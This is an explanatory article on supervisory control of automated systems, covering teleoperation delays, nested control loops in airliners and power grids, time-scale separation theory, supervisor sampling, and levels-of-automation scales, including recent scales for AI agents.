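# Supervisory control and the separation of human and machine time scales

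## What is supervisory control?

Supervisory control is an arrangement in which a person sets goals for a computer, monitors it and adjusts it from time to time, while the computer controls a physical process. Airline crews do this with autopilots, operators do it with power stations and chemical plants, and engineers on the ground do it with spacecraft. The computer makes many small corrections, faster and for longer than a person could, and the person deals with whatever the designers did not foresee. The idea arose in the 1960s from a problem with robot arms.

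### Robot arms and signal delay

In the 1940s R. C. Goertz of Argonne National Laboratory began developing "master-slave" manipulators, which let workers handle radioactive material from behind a protective wall. The operator moved a master arm, a slave arm on the far side copied the motion, and the operator felt any resistance the slave arm met. Engineers soon replaced the mechanical linkage with electrical and hydraulic drives and added closed-circuit television. The operator could then work from any distance, but over a long enough distance the signal takes a noticeable time to arrive.

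In *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, Ferrell (1965) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) put a delay between master and slave and had people carry out simple and complex tasks. Most of them adopted the same strategy without being told to, making a move, stopping until they could see the result, and then moving again. This is sensible because a person who keeps acting on delayed feedback corrects errors that no longer exist, and those corrections become new errors.

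William Ferrell and his colleague Thomas Sheridan drew the consequence two years later in IEEE Spectrum (1967). Under move-and-wait, each move costs one full wait, so the time for a task is roughly

T ≈ T₀ + N × d

where T₀ is the time the task takes without delay, N the number of separate moves and d the time for a signal to go out and come back. For the Moon d is about 2.6 seconds. A task of 20 moves then includes 52 seconds of waiting, and Ferrell and Sheridan thought that a lunar delay "might be tolerable". For Mars they gave a minimum of 188 seconds and called it excessive. (That looks like the one-way time. At its closest Mars is about 56 million kilometres away, so the round trip takes more than six minutes, and the same 20 moves would include some two hours of waiting.) The speed of light fixes d, but N is open to design.

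Ferrell and Sheridan saw two ways to reduce N. One was to build a robot that could work entirely alone, which was not possible in 1967 for tasks that had not been defined in detail beforehand. They preferred to split control between two levels. A computer at the far end would read the arm's sensors and make routine decisions, and the operator would occasionally send it a sequence of subgoals. One command to grasp an object would replace a dozen small nudges. The hand could stop closing without waiting for a touch signal to cross space, because the computer reacting to that signal would be next to the hand. The operator would also have a local computer with a model of the distant arm, to try a command and see the predicted result at once.

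They also calculated how much a human subgoal reduces the machine's search. For a flat workspace with a pair of jaws and two blocks, each with ten possible positions in each direction, and jaws that can be open or closed, there are two million possible states. A computer looking for the optimal sequence of moves by brute force has to search all of them. If a person says "move block B out of the way, then move block A", the computer needs only two searches of 20,000 states each. Modern computers can easily search two million states, but each additional block multiplies the number by a hundred.

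Automatic routines had mixed effects in an early MIT simulation by S. G. McCandlish. People had to lift a simulated block out of one hole and put it in another with as few commands as possible, and after many hours of practice they could call on automatic routines for parts of the job. The routines eventually reduced the number of commands, though not at first, and the operators got worse at the part they still did by hand. When the routines had bugs, the operators kept calling up the display to make sure the system was still working, and an operator who has to check every step is almost back to moving and waiting.

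Sheridan recalled in a later survey, *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, that delay soon caused trouble on a real mission, that of the lunar lander Surveyor. But Hill and Bliss, at Stanford Research Institute, found that supervisory control had an advantage with no delay as well as with a three-second one. In *Superman*, a study of arms for undersea vehicles, Brooks and Sheridan (1979) had people fetch tools, remove nuts, turn valves and dig, both by hand control and with a computer's help. Even with no delay and a clear view, supervisory control could improve on every form of manual control except the master-slave arm with force feedback, essentially the device that Goertz had started with. Where a person has a direct link of that quality, there is much less reason to put a computer in between.

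### The strict and the broad definition

A control loop repeatedly measures a quantity, compares it with a target and corrects the difference. A thermostat, for example, measures a room's temperature, compares it with the 20 degrees somebody has set, and switches the heating on or off. Engineers call the target value the set point. The person who chooses it directs the loop but does not take part in running it.

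By the early 1980s, computers were closing control loops in aircraft, ships, refineries and power stations. In 1983 a committee of the US National Research Council held a workshop on how to study the people who oversee these machines. The workshop's report, *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), defines supervisory control in a strict and a broad sense. In the strict sense, one or more people set the initial conditions for a computer, adjust it intermittently and receive information from it, while the computer closes a control loop through sensors, the surroundings and effectors (the parts that act, such as motors and valves). In the broad sense, the computer need only turn raw data into a summary display or break a command down into detailed actions, even if it gets no immediate feedback.

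The difference shows when conditions change after the command. If someone opens a window and the room cools, a thermostat turns the heating up. A timer that runs the boiler from six to seven every morning does so whatever the weather, which engineers call open-loop control. Sheridan and Hennessy note that the supervisor may not know which kind is in use, because he or she sees the process only through the computer. Only the strict sense matters for questions about speed, because only there does the machine correct errors between one human command and the next.

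The name comes from an analogy with an office. A manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and summarize the results for the manager. The more capable the staff, the less involved the manager has to be. A simple example from Sheridan and Hennessy is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button, briefly overriding the automatic closing of the door.

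In supervisory control, the machine's control loop acts and corrects quickly, while a person directs it at longer intervals. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, distinguishes a computer that communicates with the person in terms that suit people from one or more computers that run the tasks. Communication between the two kinds of computer is typically delayed or limited in how much information gets through. This can happen because they are far apart or because one supervisor handles several machines. A supervisor with ten machines communicates with each only now and then, even if all ten are in the next room.

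Engineers later drew up scales for how much control is left to the machine. *Telerobotics* (Niemeyer, 2016) describes a spectrum with direct control at one end, where the user steers every motion of the robot, and supervisory control at the other, where commands and feedback pass at a very high level.

The term "supervisory control" has two other uses. In industry, "supervisory control and data acquisition" (SCADA) refers to the systems staff use to oversee pipelines, waterworks and similar plant from a central room. In control theory, "supervisory control" refers to Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham's mathematical theory of how to restrict what a system driven by discrete events can do.

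### Five functions and three loops

Sheridan and Hennessy divide the supervisor's work into five functions:

- **Plan:** decide what the computer should do, with what subgoals, and when it should stop.
- **Instruct:** put that plan into the computer.
- **Monitor:** watch the automatic operation and, if need be, adjust a set point while automatic control carries on.
- **Intervene:** break into the automatic loop, to stop one task and start another, to deal with an emergency or to make a repair.
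- **Learn:** take from experience whatever helps to plan better.

In his own report of the same year, Sheridan lists six functions because he treats detecting that the machine has failed or finished as a separate one. The difference is mostly in how the functions are counted, though a supervisor must detect a failure before intervening.

The functions feed back into one another at different speeds, and Sheridan and Hennessy arrange them in three nested loops. The shortest lies inside monitoring, where the supervisor looks, adjusts a set point and looks again, with little or no delay. The intermediate loop runs from intervening back to instructing, because a supervisor who has stopped the machine has to tell it what to do next. The longest runs from learning back to planning. Ordinary operation stays within the shortest loop. Small faults and routine starts and stops take the supervisor into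 the intermediate loop, and major faults and shutdowns involve the longest. Sheridan and Hennessy give no figures for the delays, which would be hard to do for a scheme meant to cover both aircraft and oil refineries. All three loops describe what the person does. The computer's own control loop runs beneath them and is normally much faster.

### An airliner from the inside

A modern airliner has all of this in one cockpit. Current types typically have closed-loop flight controls, full-time automatic throttles and flight-management computers, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The autopilot itself has two loops, as *Importance of Control Engineering* (2019), on the engineer's blog petersengineering, explains. The outer loop calculates the pitch (nose up or down) or roll (bank to left or right) a manoeuvre needs, and the inner loop makes the aircraft hold it. With the crew on top,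 there are four layers. The times in the table are rough orders of magnitude for a large jet in cruise, not measurements of a particular type.

| Layer | What it looks after | Who or what gives it its target | Rough time scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner loop | Pitch and roll | Outer loop | Under a second to a few seconds |
| Outer loop | Altitude, heading, speed | Crew or flight-management computer | Several seconds to a minute |
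| Flight-management computer | Route, climb and descent | Crew | Minutes to hours |
| Crew | The flight as a whole | Airline and air traffic control | Minutes to hours; days or more for learning |

Each layer's output is the set point for the layer below. When the crew selects 37,000 feet, for example, the outer loop compares that with the current altitude and sets a pitch target, say three degrees nose-up. The inner loop then moves the control surfaces to reach and hold that pitch. If a gust pushes the nose down, the inner loop corrects it within seconds, before the altitude has changed much, and the crew doesn't have to act. "Fast" and "slow" are relative terms, since the outer loop is slower than the inner loop but faster than the crew.

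A seven-hour flight across the Atlantic illustrates the five functions. An hour or more before take-off, the crew starts planning the route, the altitude, the fuel load and which airport to use if the destination closes. They instruct the aircraft by entering the route into the flight-management computer, waypoint by waypoint, and choosing the autopilot's modes. This takes some minutes and determines what the aircraft will do for hours.

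In cruise, the pilots monitor the flight, and every few minutes one of them compares position, fuel and engine readings with the plan. When air traffic control clears the flight to climb, a pilot dials in the new altitude and watches the aircraft level off there. In this short loop, the pilot changes a set point while the automatic control keeps running.

Then a line of thunderstorms appears ahead. A pilot takes the autopilot off the stored route and gives it a heading around the storm. The inner loop continues as before, but the crew has interrupted one task and started another. Once past the weather, they have to tell the flight-management computer where to rejoin the route. This return from intervening to instructing is the intermediate loop, and it may take a quarter of an hour. In an emergency the pilots can disconnect the autopilot and fly by hand, which makes them part of the fast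 layer.

Learning comes last and takes longest. If the descent began too late and the aircraft arrived high and fast, the crew can start down earlier next time, and after enough such reports the airline may change its procedure for all crews. The autopilot plays no part in this learning, since it holds whatever altitude it is given until somebody changes it.

On a quiet flight, the pilots may touch the controls for only a few minutes out of seven hours. Sheridan and Hennessy identified a drawback of this arrangement in 1984. Activity on one level of a layered system is largely hidden from the other levels, which is efficient while all goes well but can make it very hard for the supervisor to work out the system's state when something goes wrong. A crew that has seen only a steady altitude for hours doesn't know how much the inner loop is correcting to hold it.

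## Why can a slow controller direct a fast one?

An airline crew can leave the autopilot's inner loop alone because that loop finishes each correction long before the crew needs to act. The same principle holds when both controllers are automatic, and engineers worked out most of the theory on such machines. An electric motor is a simple example.

To hold a motor at a chosen speed, engineers usually put one control loop inside another. The outer loop compares the motor's speed with the set point and turns the difference into a target for the current in the coils. The inner loop adjusts the voltage until the current reaches that target. Current in a coil can change much faster than a heavy rotor can speed up, so the inner loop is naturally faster, according to *Robust Control Approaches for Minimizing the Bandwidth Ratio in Multi-Loop Control* (2022). The outer loop can therefore ignore how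 the current reaches its target.

### How much faster must the inner loop be?

Engineers express the requirement as a ratio, the time constant of the outer loop divided by that of the inner loop. (A time constant is the time a system takes to complete about 63% of its response to a change.) *On the Dynamics of Control* (2025) gives 3 to 10 as the usual design range. McMillan, in *Five Rules*, a one-page list for process engineers, asks for at least 5 so that the loops don't interfere with each other. The chemical engineer Skogestad (2023), in *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements*, recommends a minimum of 4, and 10 if possible, and warns that the loops start to interact and resonate at about 3 or less.

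The figure of 4 comes out of a short calculation. If each loop behaves in the simplest possible way (a "first-order" response), the two together obey

τ₁τ₂s² + τ₁s + 1 = 0

where τ₁ is the time constant of the outer loop, τ₂ that of the inner loop, and the solutions s describe how a disturbance dies away. The quadratic formula puts τ₁² − 4τ₁τ₂ under a square root. If that quantity is negative, the system swings back and forth around its target. It isn't negative as long as τ₁ is at least four times τ₂.

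Overshoot increases only gradually as the ratio falls below 4, though. In the same model, a ratio of 3 gives an overshoot of less than half a percent, and even two equally fast loops overshoot by only about 16%. Real loops do worse because they contain delays and their speed changes over time. If an inner loop slows to half its speed, a ratio of 4 becomes 2, which is why Skogestad prefers 10. A ratio that large makes the higher layers slow. If the innermost loop has a time constant of one second and each of three further layers is ten times slower than the one below it, the highest layer has a time constant of 1,000 seconds, or nearly 17 minutes.

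The upper layer can use a much simpler model of the process. Skogestad describes chemical plants where the top layer calculates the most profitable operating point from a steady-state model, which leaves out changes over time. This works because the lower layers have settled before the next calculation starts. It works badly for a batch process, which never reaches a steady state.

### What an impatient supervisor sees

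The same arithmetic applies when the outer controller is a person. Suppose the fast layer has a time constant τ and the supervisor reviews it every T. By the next look, it has completed this share of a change:

1 − e^(−T/τ)

An automatic heater keeps a tank of liquid at 60 °C, and its control loop has a time constant of ten minutes. An operator changes the set point to 70 °C.

| Time until the next look | Share of the change completed | Temperature |
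|---|---|---|
| τ (10 minutes) | 63% | 66.3 °C |
| 2τ (20 minutes) | 86% | 68.6 °C |
| 3τ (30 minutes) | 95% | 69.5 °C |
| 4τ (40 minutes) | 98% | 69.8 °C |
| 5τ (50 minutes) | 99% | 69.9 °C |

An operator who checks after ten minutes and doesn't allow for the delay sees 66.3 °C and concludes that the heater has fallen 3.7 degrees short, so he raises the set point to 73.7 °C. Ten minutes later the tank is at 71.0 °C, and he lowers the set point by one degree. Ten minutes after that the tank has risen to 72.1 °C, even though he has just turned it down. He gets back to about 70 °C only after 50 minutes and several more corrections. A colleague who set 70 °C and went away would have been at 69.9 °C by then. The heater was working correctly, but the operator was reacting to a change that was still under way. The people in Ferrell's delay experiments avoided this mistake by moving and then waiting.

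### The general form

Mathematicians write a system with a fast and a slow part as a pair of equations:

dx/dt = f(x, z)

ε dz/dt = g(x, z)

Here x is the slow variable, z is the fast one and ε is a small number, roughly the time constant of the fast part divided by that of the slow part. In the tank, x would be the set point and z the temperature. Dividing the second equation by ε shows that z changes at the rate g/ε, which is very large unless g is close to zero, so z quickly moves to a value where g(x, z) = 0. If that value is φ(x), the first equation becomes dx/dt = f(x, φ(x)), which no longer contains z, and whoever controls x can work as if z were always at φ(x).

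In 1952, the Soviet mathematician Andrei Tikhonov proved conditions under which this shortcut is valid. When the slow variable is held still, the fast part must settle at a resting point and return there after a small push. *A method of 'speed coefficients' for biochemical model reduction* (2014), which applies the theorem to signalling inside cells, states this requirement for every value the slow variable passes through. The fast part must also start close enough to the resting point to settle there. If these conditions hold and ε is small, the full system first moves quickly to near the resting point and then follows the simplified equation.

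The lecture notes *Perturbation theory of dynamical systems* put the remaining error at about the size of ε. For example, if the set point rises steadily by one degree an hour and the fast loop has a time constant of six minutes (a tenth of an hour), the temperature trails the set point by a tenth of a degree. Skogestad's range of 4 to 10 corresponds to an ε between 0.25 and 0.1.

The theorem guarantees that some sufficiently small ε exists for any chosen accuracy, but it doesn't give a value for ε, so engineers still need rules of thumb. It also doesn't require the outer loop to be the slow one. The outer loop is faster, for example, in the small electricity networks studied in *Stability of DC Microgrids with Nested Nonlinear Control Frameworks* (2025).

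The more serious problem is that a resting point can disappear. On a heavily loaded power line, demand may rise for hours while the voltage settles after every small increase. At some level of demand, the line can no longer deliver the power at any voltage, and the voltage collapses quickly even though demand is still rising slowly.

### Rooms, vehicles and power grids

The economist Herbert Simon gave a reason why so many systems divide into fast and slow parts. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he imagined a building perfectly insulated from the outside. Good but imperfect insulation separates its rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles all start at different temperatures, those within each room reach nearly the same temperature after some hours, but the whole building takes days to even out.

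Simon called such systems "nearly decomposable". Each part behaves almost independently of the others over a short period, and over a long period the parts affect one another only through their totals or averages. Someone who wants to move heat between rooms therefore needs only one temperature per room and can ignore the differences between cubicles. A supervisor who works from summaries relies on the same property.

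*Thinking Fast and Slow* (2017), a paper on control at several speeds, points out that a slow controller's actions change the conditions for the fast one, while the fast one's actions change the state that the slow one observes. The two may therefore not separate cleanly, and designers need to know how large an error they introduce by treating them as separate.

James Albus, an engineer at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, built this kind of hierarchy into a reference architecture, a standard plan for the control software of robots and factories. Each level plans about ten times as far ahead as the level below it. In the version for the US Army's experimental unmanned vehicles, the servo level plans 0.05 seconds ahead, the next level half a second, the next 5 seconds and the level for the whole vehicle 50 seconds. A section of vehicles plans 10 minutes ahead, a platoon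 2 hours and a battalion 24 hours. A commander who thinks in hours can direct motors that respond in hundredths of a second because each layer in between covers part of the gap.

The electricity grid is probably the largest example. The generators on a European grid turn in step at a frequency of 50 hertz (cycles per second). If a power station drops out, the others slow down and the frequency falls. Operators on the European mainland plan for the sudden loss of 3,000 megawatts, about the output of two of the largest nuclear reactors. Suppose this happens when 200,000 megawatts of generation are running and the spinning machines hold as much energy as five seconds of full output. The frequency would fall by about 0.075 hertz per second. It would reach 49 hertz, where automatic systems start disconnecting customers, in roughly 13 seconds. A control-room engineer could not diagnose the fault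 and start another power station in that time.

When a failure lowers the grid's frequency, automatic controllers at the power stations act first. They raise output in proportion to the fall and must deliver their full reserve within 30 seconds. This stops the fall but leaves the frequency slightly low, because the extra output lasts only as long as the deviation does. A central computer then raises the set points of selected stations over the next few minutes and brings the frequency back to 50 hertz. Human dispatchers act last. Over about 15 minutes, they order other stations to produce more, which frees the automatic reserve for the next failure. They also plan output hours or a day ahead.

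### How often must the supervisor look?

A supervisor also has to notice when a target needs changing. *The Human Operator as a Monitor and Controller* (Senders, 1964) starts from the fact that the eyes can fixate on only one place at a time, so a person with several instruments has to sample them in turn. Communication engineers already had a theorem that 2W samples per second are enough to reconstruct a signal with no swings faster than W cycles per second. A tank whose temperature swings no faster than once an hour therefore needs a look every half hour. An observer who can read the rate of change as well as the value needs to look only half as often.

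Senders tested the idea with five students who watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a limit. The pointers moved randomly, with bandwidths (the W of the theorem) from 0.08 to 0.64 cycles per second. The students glanced at each dial about 0.05 + 2.44W times per second, a slightly steeper rise than the theory's 2W. Moray (1980), in *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control*, adds that beginners may look at the dials in clockwise order, and that people approach the theoretical pattern only after hours of practice, without being aware of it.

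Later experiments with six dials fitted the theory less well. The glance rate was 0.18 + 0.61W, so the fastest dial got about half the looks it needed and the slowest about three times as many as it needed. Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966), in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, took their results as strong support for the simple theory. That seems generous, since the theory predicts a slope of 2, although busier dials did get more looks.

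Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018), in *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*, repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 students and modern eye-tracking equipment and got nearly the same line relating glances to bandwidth. They could also record what the pointers were doing at each glance, which Senders could not. The students were two to three times as likely to look at a pointer close to its limit as at one 45 degrees away, so they were using what they saw to decide where to look next. Glances followed bandwidth much more closely when the busiest dials were in the middle. The students had no other task, yet they caught only about half of the crossings, counting responses up to half a second before or after each one.

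Those pointers moved within seconds, which made the test hard. In supervisory control, the inner loop removes most of the fast movement before the supervisor sees it. An airline crew, for example, mainly sees slow changes in fuel, weather and position. Moray similarly observes that humans can't control very fast processes, so designers either let a process run slowly or automate it.

The sampling theorem ignores the cost of looking, which matters for a supervisor with other work. Sheridan (1970), in *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample*, treated the interval as a trade-off, in which the supervisor resets the controls at each look and chooses the wait that gives the best overall payoff. A simple version shows the idea. Let each look cost c, and let the expected loss from an unattended process grow steadily with the time since the last look, at a rate r. The average cost per minute is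 then

c/T + rT/2

which is lowest at T = √(2c/r). With c = 8 and r = 1 the best interval is four minutes. Looking every minute, or only every 16 minutes, costs about twice as much. Looks that are four times as expensive should come half as often.

People don't always follow such a rule. In the experiment described in *Supervisory sampling and control*, they tended to avoid long intervals between looks even when these were optimal. Looking too often wastes effort but is safer than looking too rarely.

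The choice of target also affects how often someone has to step in. Skogestad suggests that a marathon runner who wants the shortest possible time should aim for a constant heart rate rather than a constant speed, because the best heart rate stays almost the same while the best speed changes with every hill. The runner can then go longer without changing the target.

This applies only to changes with a known maximum speed. A pipe can burst suddenly, so no sampling interval guarantees that the supervisor will have advance warning. If it bursts at a random moment between two checks, the next check comes half an interval later on average. An alarm shortens this delay, but the supervisor still needs time to understand it and act.

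### Four conditions

A slow person can direct a fast machine if four conditions hold:

1. The fast layer settles between interventions. With four or five time constants between looks, the supervisor sees the result of the last command instead of a machine that is still moving.
2. Only the slow layer changes the target.
3. Trouble at the slow layer's level develops slowly enough for the supervisor to sample it.
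4. The time to harm exceeds the response time, or someone can undo the harm. Time to harm runs from the start of a fault to unacceptable damage. Response time is what the supervisor needs to detect the problem, decide and act.

Condition 2 follows from Tikhonov's requirement that the fast part settle while the slow variable is held still. The fast part may influence the slow variable, since z appears in the equation for x, but only at the slow rate. For example, a temperature reading can lead the operator to choose a new target. If the heater's controller moved the target at the heater's speed, the temperature would have no fixed value to settle at, and the target would already have changed by the time the operator checked it. A machine that sets its own subgoals is more likely to violate this condition than any of the others.

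The grid shows how designers deal with problems that fail condition 4. A dispatcher can't respond within 13 seconds, so the automatic layer does that job, and its reserve then gives the dispatcher the 15 minutes a person needs. Moray lists some exceptions to this division, where people still face very fast events, including the last phase of landing a high-performance aircraft, driving at speed in traffic and the first seconds of a failure in a nuclear power plant.

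A faster machine makes condition 1 easier to meet. If the tank's heater had a time constant of one minute instead of ten, an operator who looked after ten minutes would see the change more than 99.99% complete, and the impatient operator's problem would disappear. In Tikhonov's terms, ε would be smaller and the approximation better. So speed alone doesn't make the scheme fail, however large the gap between person and machine.

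A faster heater can cause trouble through condition 4. If the operator types a set point of 170 °C instead of 70 °C, the tank passes 100 °C after about four and a half minutes with the slow heater and after 27 seconds with the fast one. The operator then has a tenth of the time to notice the error. A fixed limit of 90 °C on the set point removes this danger without slowing the heater.

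## How have the shares of human and machine been graded?

The operator of the tank heater chooses a temperature and the controller does the rest. Most tasks are less clearly divided between human and machine. A computer may list options, recommend one, wait for approval, or act first and report afterwards. Since 1978 researchers have drawn up scales for these arrangements, usually called "levels of automation". Engineers and regulators use them widely, although a US defence panel recommended that the Pentagon stop using them.

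### Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels

The best-known scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of underwater vehicles and arms that people control from a distance. Nobody could build a fully autonomous robot for such jobs at the time, so Sheridan and Verplank set out the possibilities between doing everything by hand and leaving everything to the computer. The table paraphrases the most cited version, from 2000, in plain words.

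| Level | What the computer does | When the person can act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Throughout |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Before the action |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Before the action |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Before the action |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Before the action, with no deadline |
| 6 | Carries out its suggestion unless the person vetoes it in time | Before the action, until a deadline |
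| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, then reports if the person asks | Afterwards, on request |
| 9 | Acts, then reports if its own rules call for it | Afterwards, perhaps |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | Never |

Up to level 5 the computer waits for the person, so it can't get ahead of its supervisor. At level 6 it goes ahead if the person doesn't answer.

Level 6 is common in ordinary software. An email provider may warn that it will delete an unused account in 30 days unless the owner logs in, and a computer may announce that it will restart in 60 seconds unless the user clicks "later". Both are at level 6, though the account owner has 43,200 times as long to respond. In the 1978 version of the level, the computer informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it", as Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) quote it in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, while the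 2000 version allows only a restricted time for a veto.

The length of the veto window determines how much control the operator has at level 6. Suppose an operator looks at a screen every ten minutes and needs one minute to decide, and the computer posts its notices at random moments. With a five-minute window, the operator has to look within the first four minutes to veto in time, which happens for 40% of notices. With a two-minute window, the figure falls to 10%. With a one-minute window, the operator can practically never veto in time, so the system effectively operates at level 7. The window has to be eleven minutes long for the operator to have time to veto every notice.

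Levels 7 and above make sense where somebody can undo the action, or where nobody could respond in time. When the frequency of the European grid falls to 49 hertz, automatic systems disconnect customers and the control room finds out afterwards. Giving operators time to veto the disconnection would only delay it.

### Four stages instead of one number

A single number is awkward for grading a system that does several things, so in 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens split the work into gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting, and graded each stage separately.

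The collision-avoidance system on airliners, TCAS, for example, queries the transponders (automatic radio responders) of nearby aircraft about once a second and works out how soon each will be at its closest. If another aircraft is going to pass too near, a voice in the cockpit tells the crew to climb or descend, roughly 15 to 35 seconds ahead depending on altitude. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate by radio so that one crew climbs and the other descends. The pilots then fly the manoeuvre.

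| Stage | Who does the work | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | TCAS tracks nearby aircraft | High |
| Analysing it | TCAS predicts the closest approach | High |
| Deciding | TCAS suggests one manoeuvre | Level 4 |
| Acting | The pilots fly it | Low |

The ten levels describe decisions, so the other stages can hardly be graded more exactly than "high" or "low". A single level for the whole of TCAS would have to average two stages in which the crew does almost nothing with one in which it does everything. On some newer Airbus aircraft the autopilot can fly the manoeuvre itself, which moves the last stage from low to high and leaves the other three unchanged.

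Level 4 also makes the advice sound more optional than it is. In July 2002 a Russian airliner and a cargo jet were on a collision course near Überlingen in southern Germany. TCAS told the airliner's crew to climb, but they followed the air traffic controller's instruction to descend. The cargo crew also descended, as their own TCAS had told them to, and the collision killed 71 people. Under the rules that came out of the accident, crews must follow TCAS even against a controller's instruction, so pilots have much less freedom to refuse, although the computer still only suggests.

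### Endsley and Kaber's scale

Mica Endsley and David Kaber designed their scale for factories, remote manipulators, air traffic control and aircraft. Kaber and Endsley (1997) describe it in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*. The human, the computer or both can perform each of four functions: monitoring the system, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. Ten of the 81 possible combinations make up the scale.

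At level 3, "batch processing", the person generates and selects the options and the computer carries them out. An autopilot set by a pilot to hold 37,000 feet fits this level. Level 9 is called "supervisory control". There the computer generates, selects and implements the options, and the person only shares in the monitoring. This use of the term is much narrower than Sheridan and Hennessy's definition, under which a crew using an autopilot is also supervising.

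The order of the levels is debatable too. At level 6 the person and the computer select together, but at level 7 the person selects alone again, from options that only the computer has generated. Level 7 is more automated than level 6 only if generating options matters more than selecting one. Endsley and Kaber tested their ten levels in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) and found that a person and a computer generating options together did worse than either alone.

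### The case against levels

The bluntest criticism of levels of autonomy is in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense. The Board's task force wanted drones and other unmanned vehicles to do more on their own, but it complained that the armed services had spent a lot of time and money defining levels and then treated them as a roadmap, as if a vehicle should progress from one level to the next.

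The Board argued that a military mission involves many functions at once, and that each may be divided differently between person and computer. A drone can follow its route unaided while a person studies the camera images, so it is at several levels at the same time. Developers who concentrated on the computer's functions neglected the displays and tools that operators needed, and the services had to fill the gaps with extra staff. The Board also thought that talk of levels added to commanders' fears of machines out of control. It held that people supervise every such system to some degree.

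This is the judgement of a panel that reviewed programmes. The Board also blamed poor design and the rush to get drones into combat for some of the same problems, so it's hard to tell how much of the trouble came from the levels. But the point about several levels at once doesn't depend on that history, and TCAS illustrates it.

The Board proposed that designers look at each system in three ways, which takes far more work than choosing a number from one to ten. They would ask what the operator of a vehicle, the leader of a section and the commander of the mission each need from the computer. They would also ask how the division of work changes between the phases of a mission, depending on factors such as the required response time. Finally, they would examine five trade-offs, such as the one between the best performance in expected situations and the ability to cope with surprises.

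Johnson and colleagues had objected a year earlier on different grounds. They think the hard part of joint work is how the two parties depend on each other, and that a level doesn't show this. For a person to stop an action at level 6, the computer has to supply its status, the reasons for its choice and how confident it is. The computer depends on the person for preferences, limits and approval. Much of the help that parties give each other is useful but optional, such as a colleague's message that he is running late. They suspect that this optional help separates great teams from good ones.

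Kaber and Endsley cite an accident that fits this argument. In 1985 an engine lost power on a China Airlines Boeing 747 high over the Pacific. The autopilot compensated for the uneven thrust, and the crew did not notice how close it was to its limit. The aircraft then rolled out of control and fell about 30,000 feet before the pilots recovered it. The autopilot was at the same level of automation as on any uneventful flight, but the crew needed a warning that it was nearing the limit of what it could correct and didn't get one.

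Johnson and colleagues raise two further problems with the scale. First, the levels may not be in order. A computer that lists options seems to have less power than one that chooses, but if it shows three options out of ten, the person may never learn about the other seven. Second, the level depends on the size of the task, and almost any machine is fully autonomous if the task is small enough. Sheridan and Verplank's title limited their scale to "a single elemental decisive step", but later users applied it to whole systems. In the Urban Challenge, a race for driverless cars run by the US defence research agency DARPA, the successful cars drove the course with no help but could not have done an errand such as buying groceries.

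### Replies, and the question of authority

Much of this criticism concerns how people used the scale. The Board wrote that Sheridan's levels began as a vocabulary for describing who is doing what at a given moment. Johnson and colleagues quote Sheridan's remark that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected. In an essay published by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, Sheridan argued that no single model covers supervisory control and that each of its functions needs its own models.

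Kaber reopened the question in 2018 by critically reviewing the evidence for what such scales predict. In their reply, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with much of the review, including that models of types and levels may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They wanted researchers to study the problems of real designers instead of artificial laboratory tasks. Their criticism is more damaging than the Board's because it also applies to people who use the scale as its inventors intended. A designer who picks a level to get a certain performance from the operators may not get it.

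The levels remain in use partly because rule-makers need short labels, which can be useful to them without being a good guide to design. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' AI systems by risk, cites the levels of driving automation as proof that such a scale can support regulation and industry practice.

Sheridan (2011), in *Adaptive Automation, Level of Automation, Allocation Authority, Supervisory Control, and Adaptive Control*, separates the level of automation from the authority to allocate, which people had been conflating. The authority to allocate is the power to decide who does what. An ordinary autopilot flies when the pilot switches it on, while a system in the US Air Force's F-16 fighters takes over and pulls up when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, then hands control back. Both fly the aircraft while engaged, so their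 levels of automation may be much the same, but in the F-16 the computer decides when the system takes over.

Johnson and colleagues make a related distinction between two meanings of autonomy. Self-sufficiency is doing a job without help, and self-directedness is freedom from outside control. A machine at level 6 may be able to do the whole job yet be free to pursue only what a person asked for.

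### Levels for AI agents

Since 2023 researchers have drawn up similar scales for AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps and act through software tools or equipment. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sorts the scales by whether they grade the agent's performance, the agent's role or the user's role. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades the user's role.

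| Level | The user's role | Who plans | How the user can change course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user | Directly, at any time |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both | By editing the plan or taking over the agent's work |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent, with the user's feedback | By pausing the agent and asking for changes |
| 4 | Approver | The agent | By refusing an action that needs approval |
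| 5 | Observer | The agent | Only by switching the agent off |

Feng and colleagues follow one user's request, to understand how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022, through all five levels. As an operator, the user does the research and has the agent summarize articles. A consultant comments on the agent's plan and tells it which literature to explore further. An approver hears from the agent when it needs a password or confirmation of the report's format. An observer gets a finished report.

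Supervisory control covers only the middle of this scale. At level 1 the user does the steering. At level 5 the user can watch but can't adjust anything, whereas Sheridan and Hennessy's definition of supervisory control includes intermittent adjustment. Level 4 corresponds to more than one of Sheridan and Verplank's levels, because the agent is at their level 5 for actions on the approval list and at their level 7 or 8 for everything else. So the Board's objection about systems being at several levels at once also applies to AI agents.

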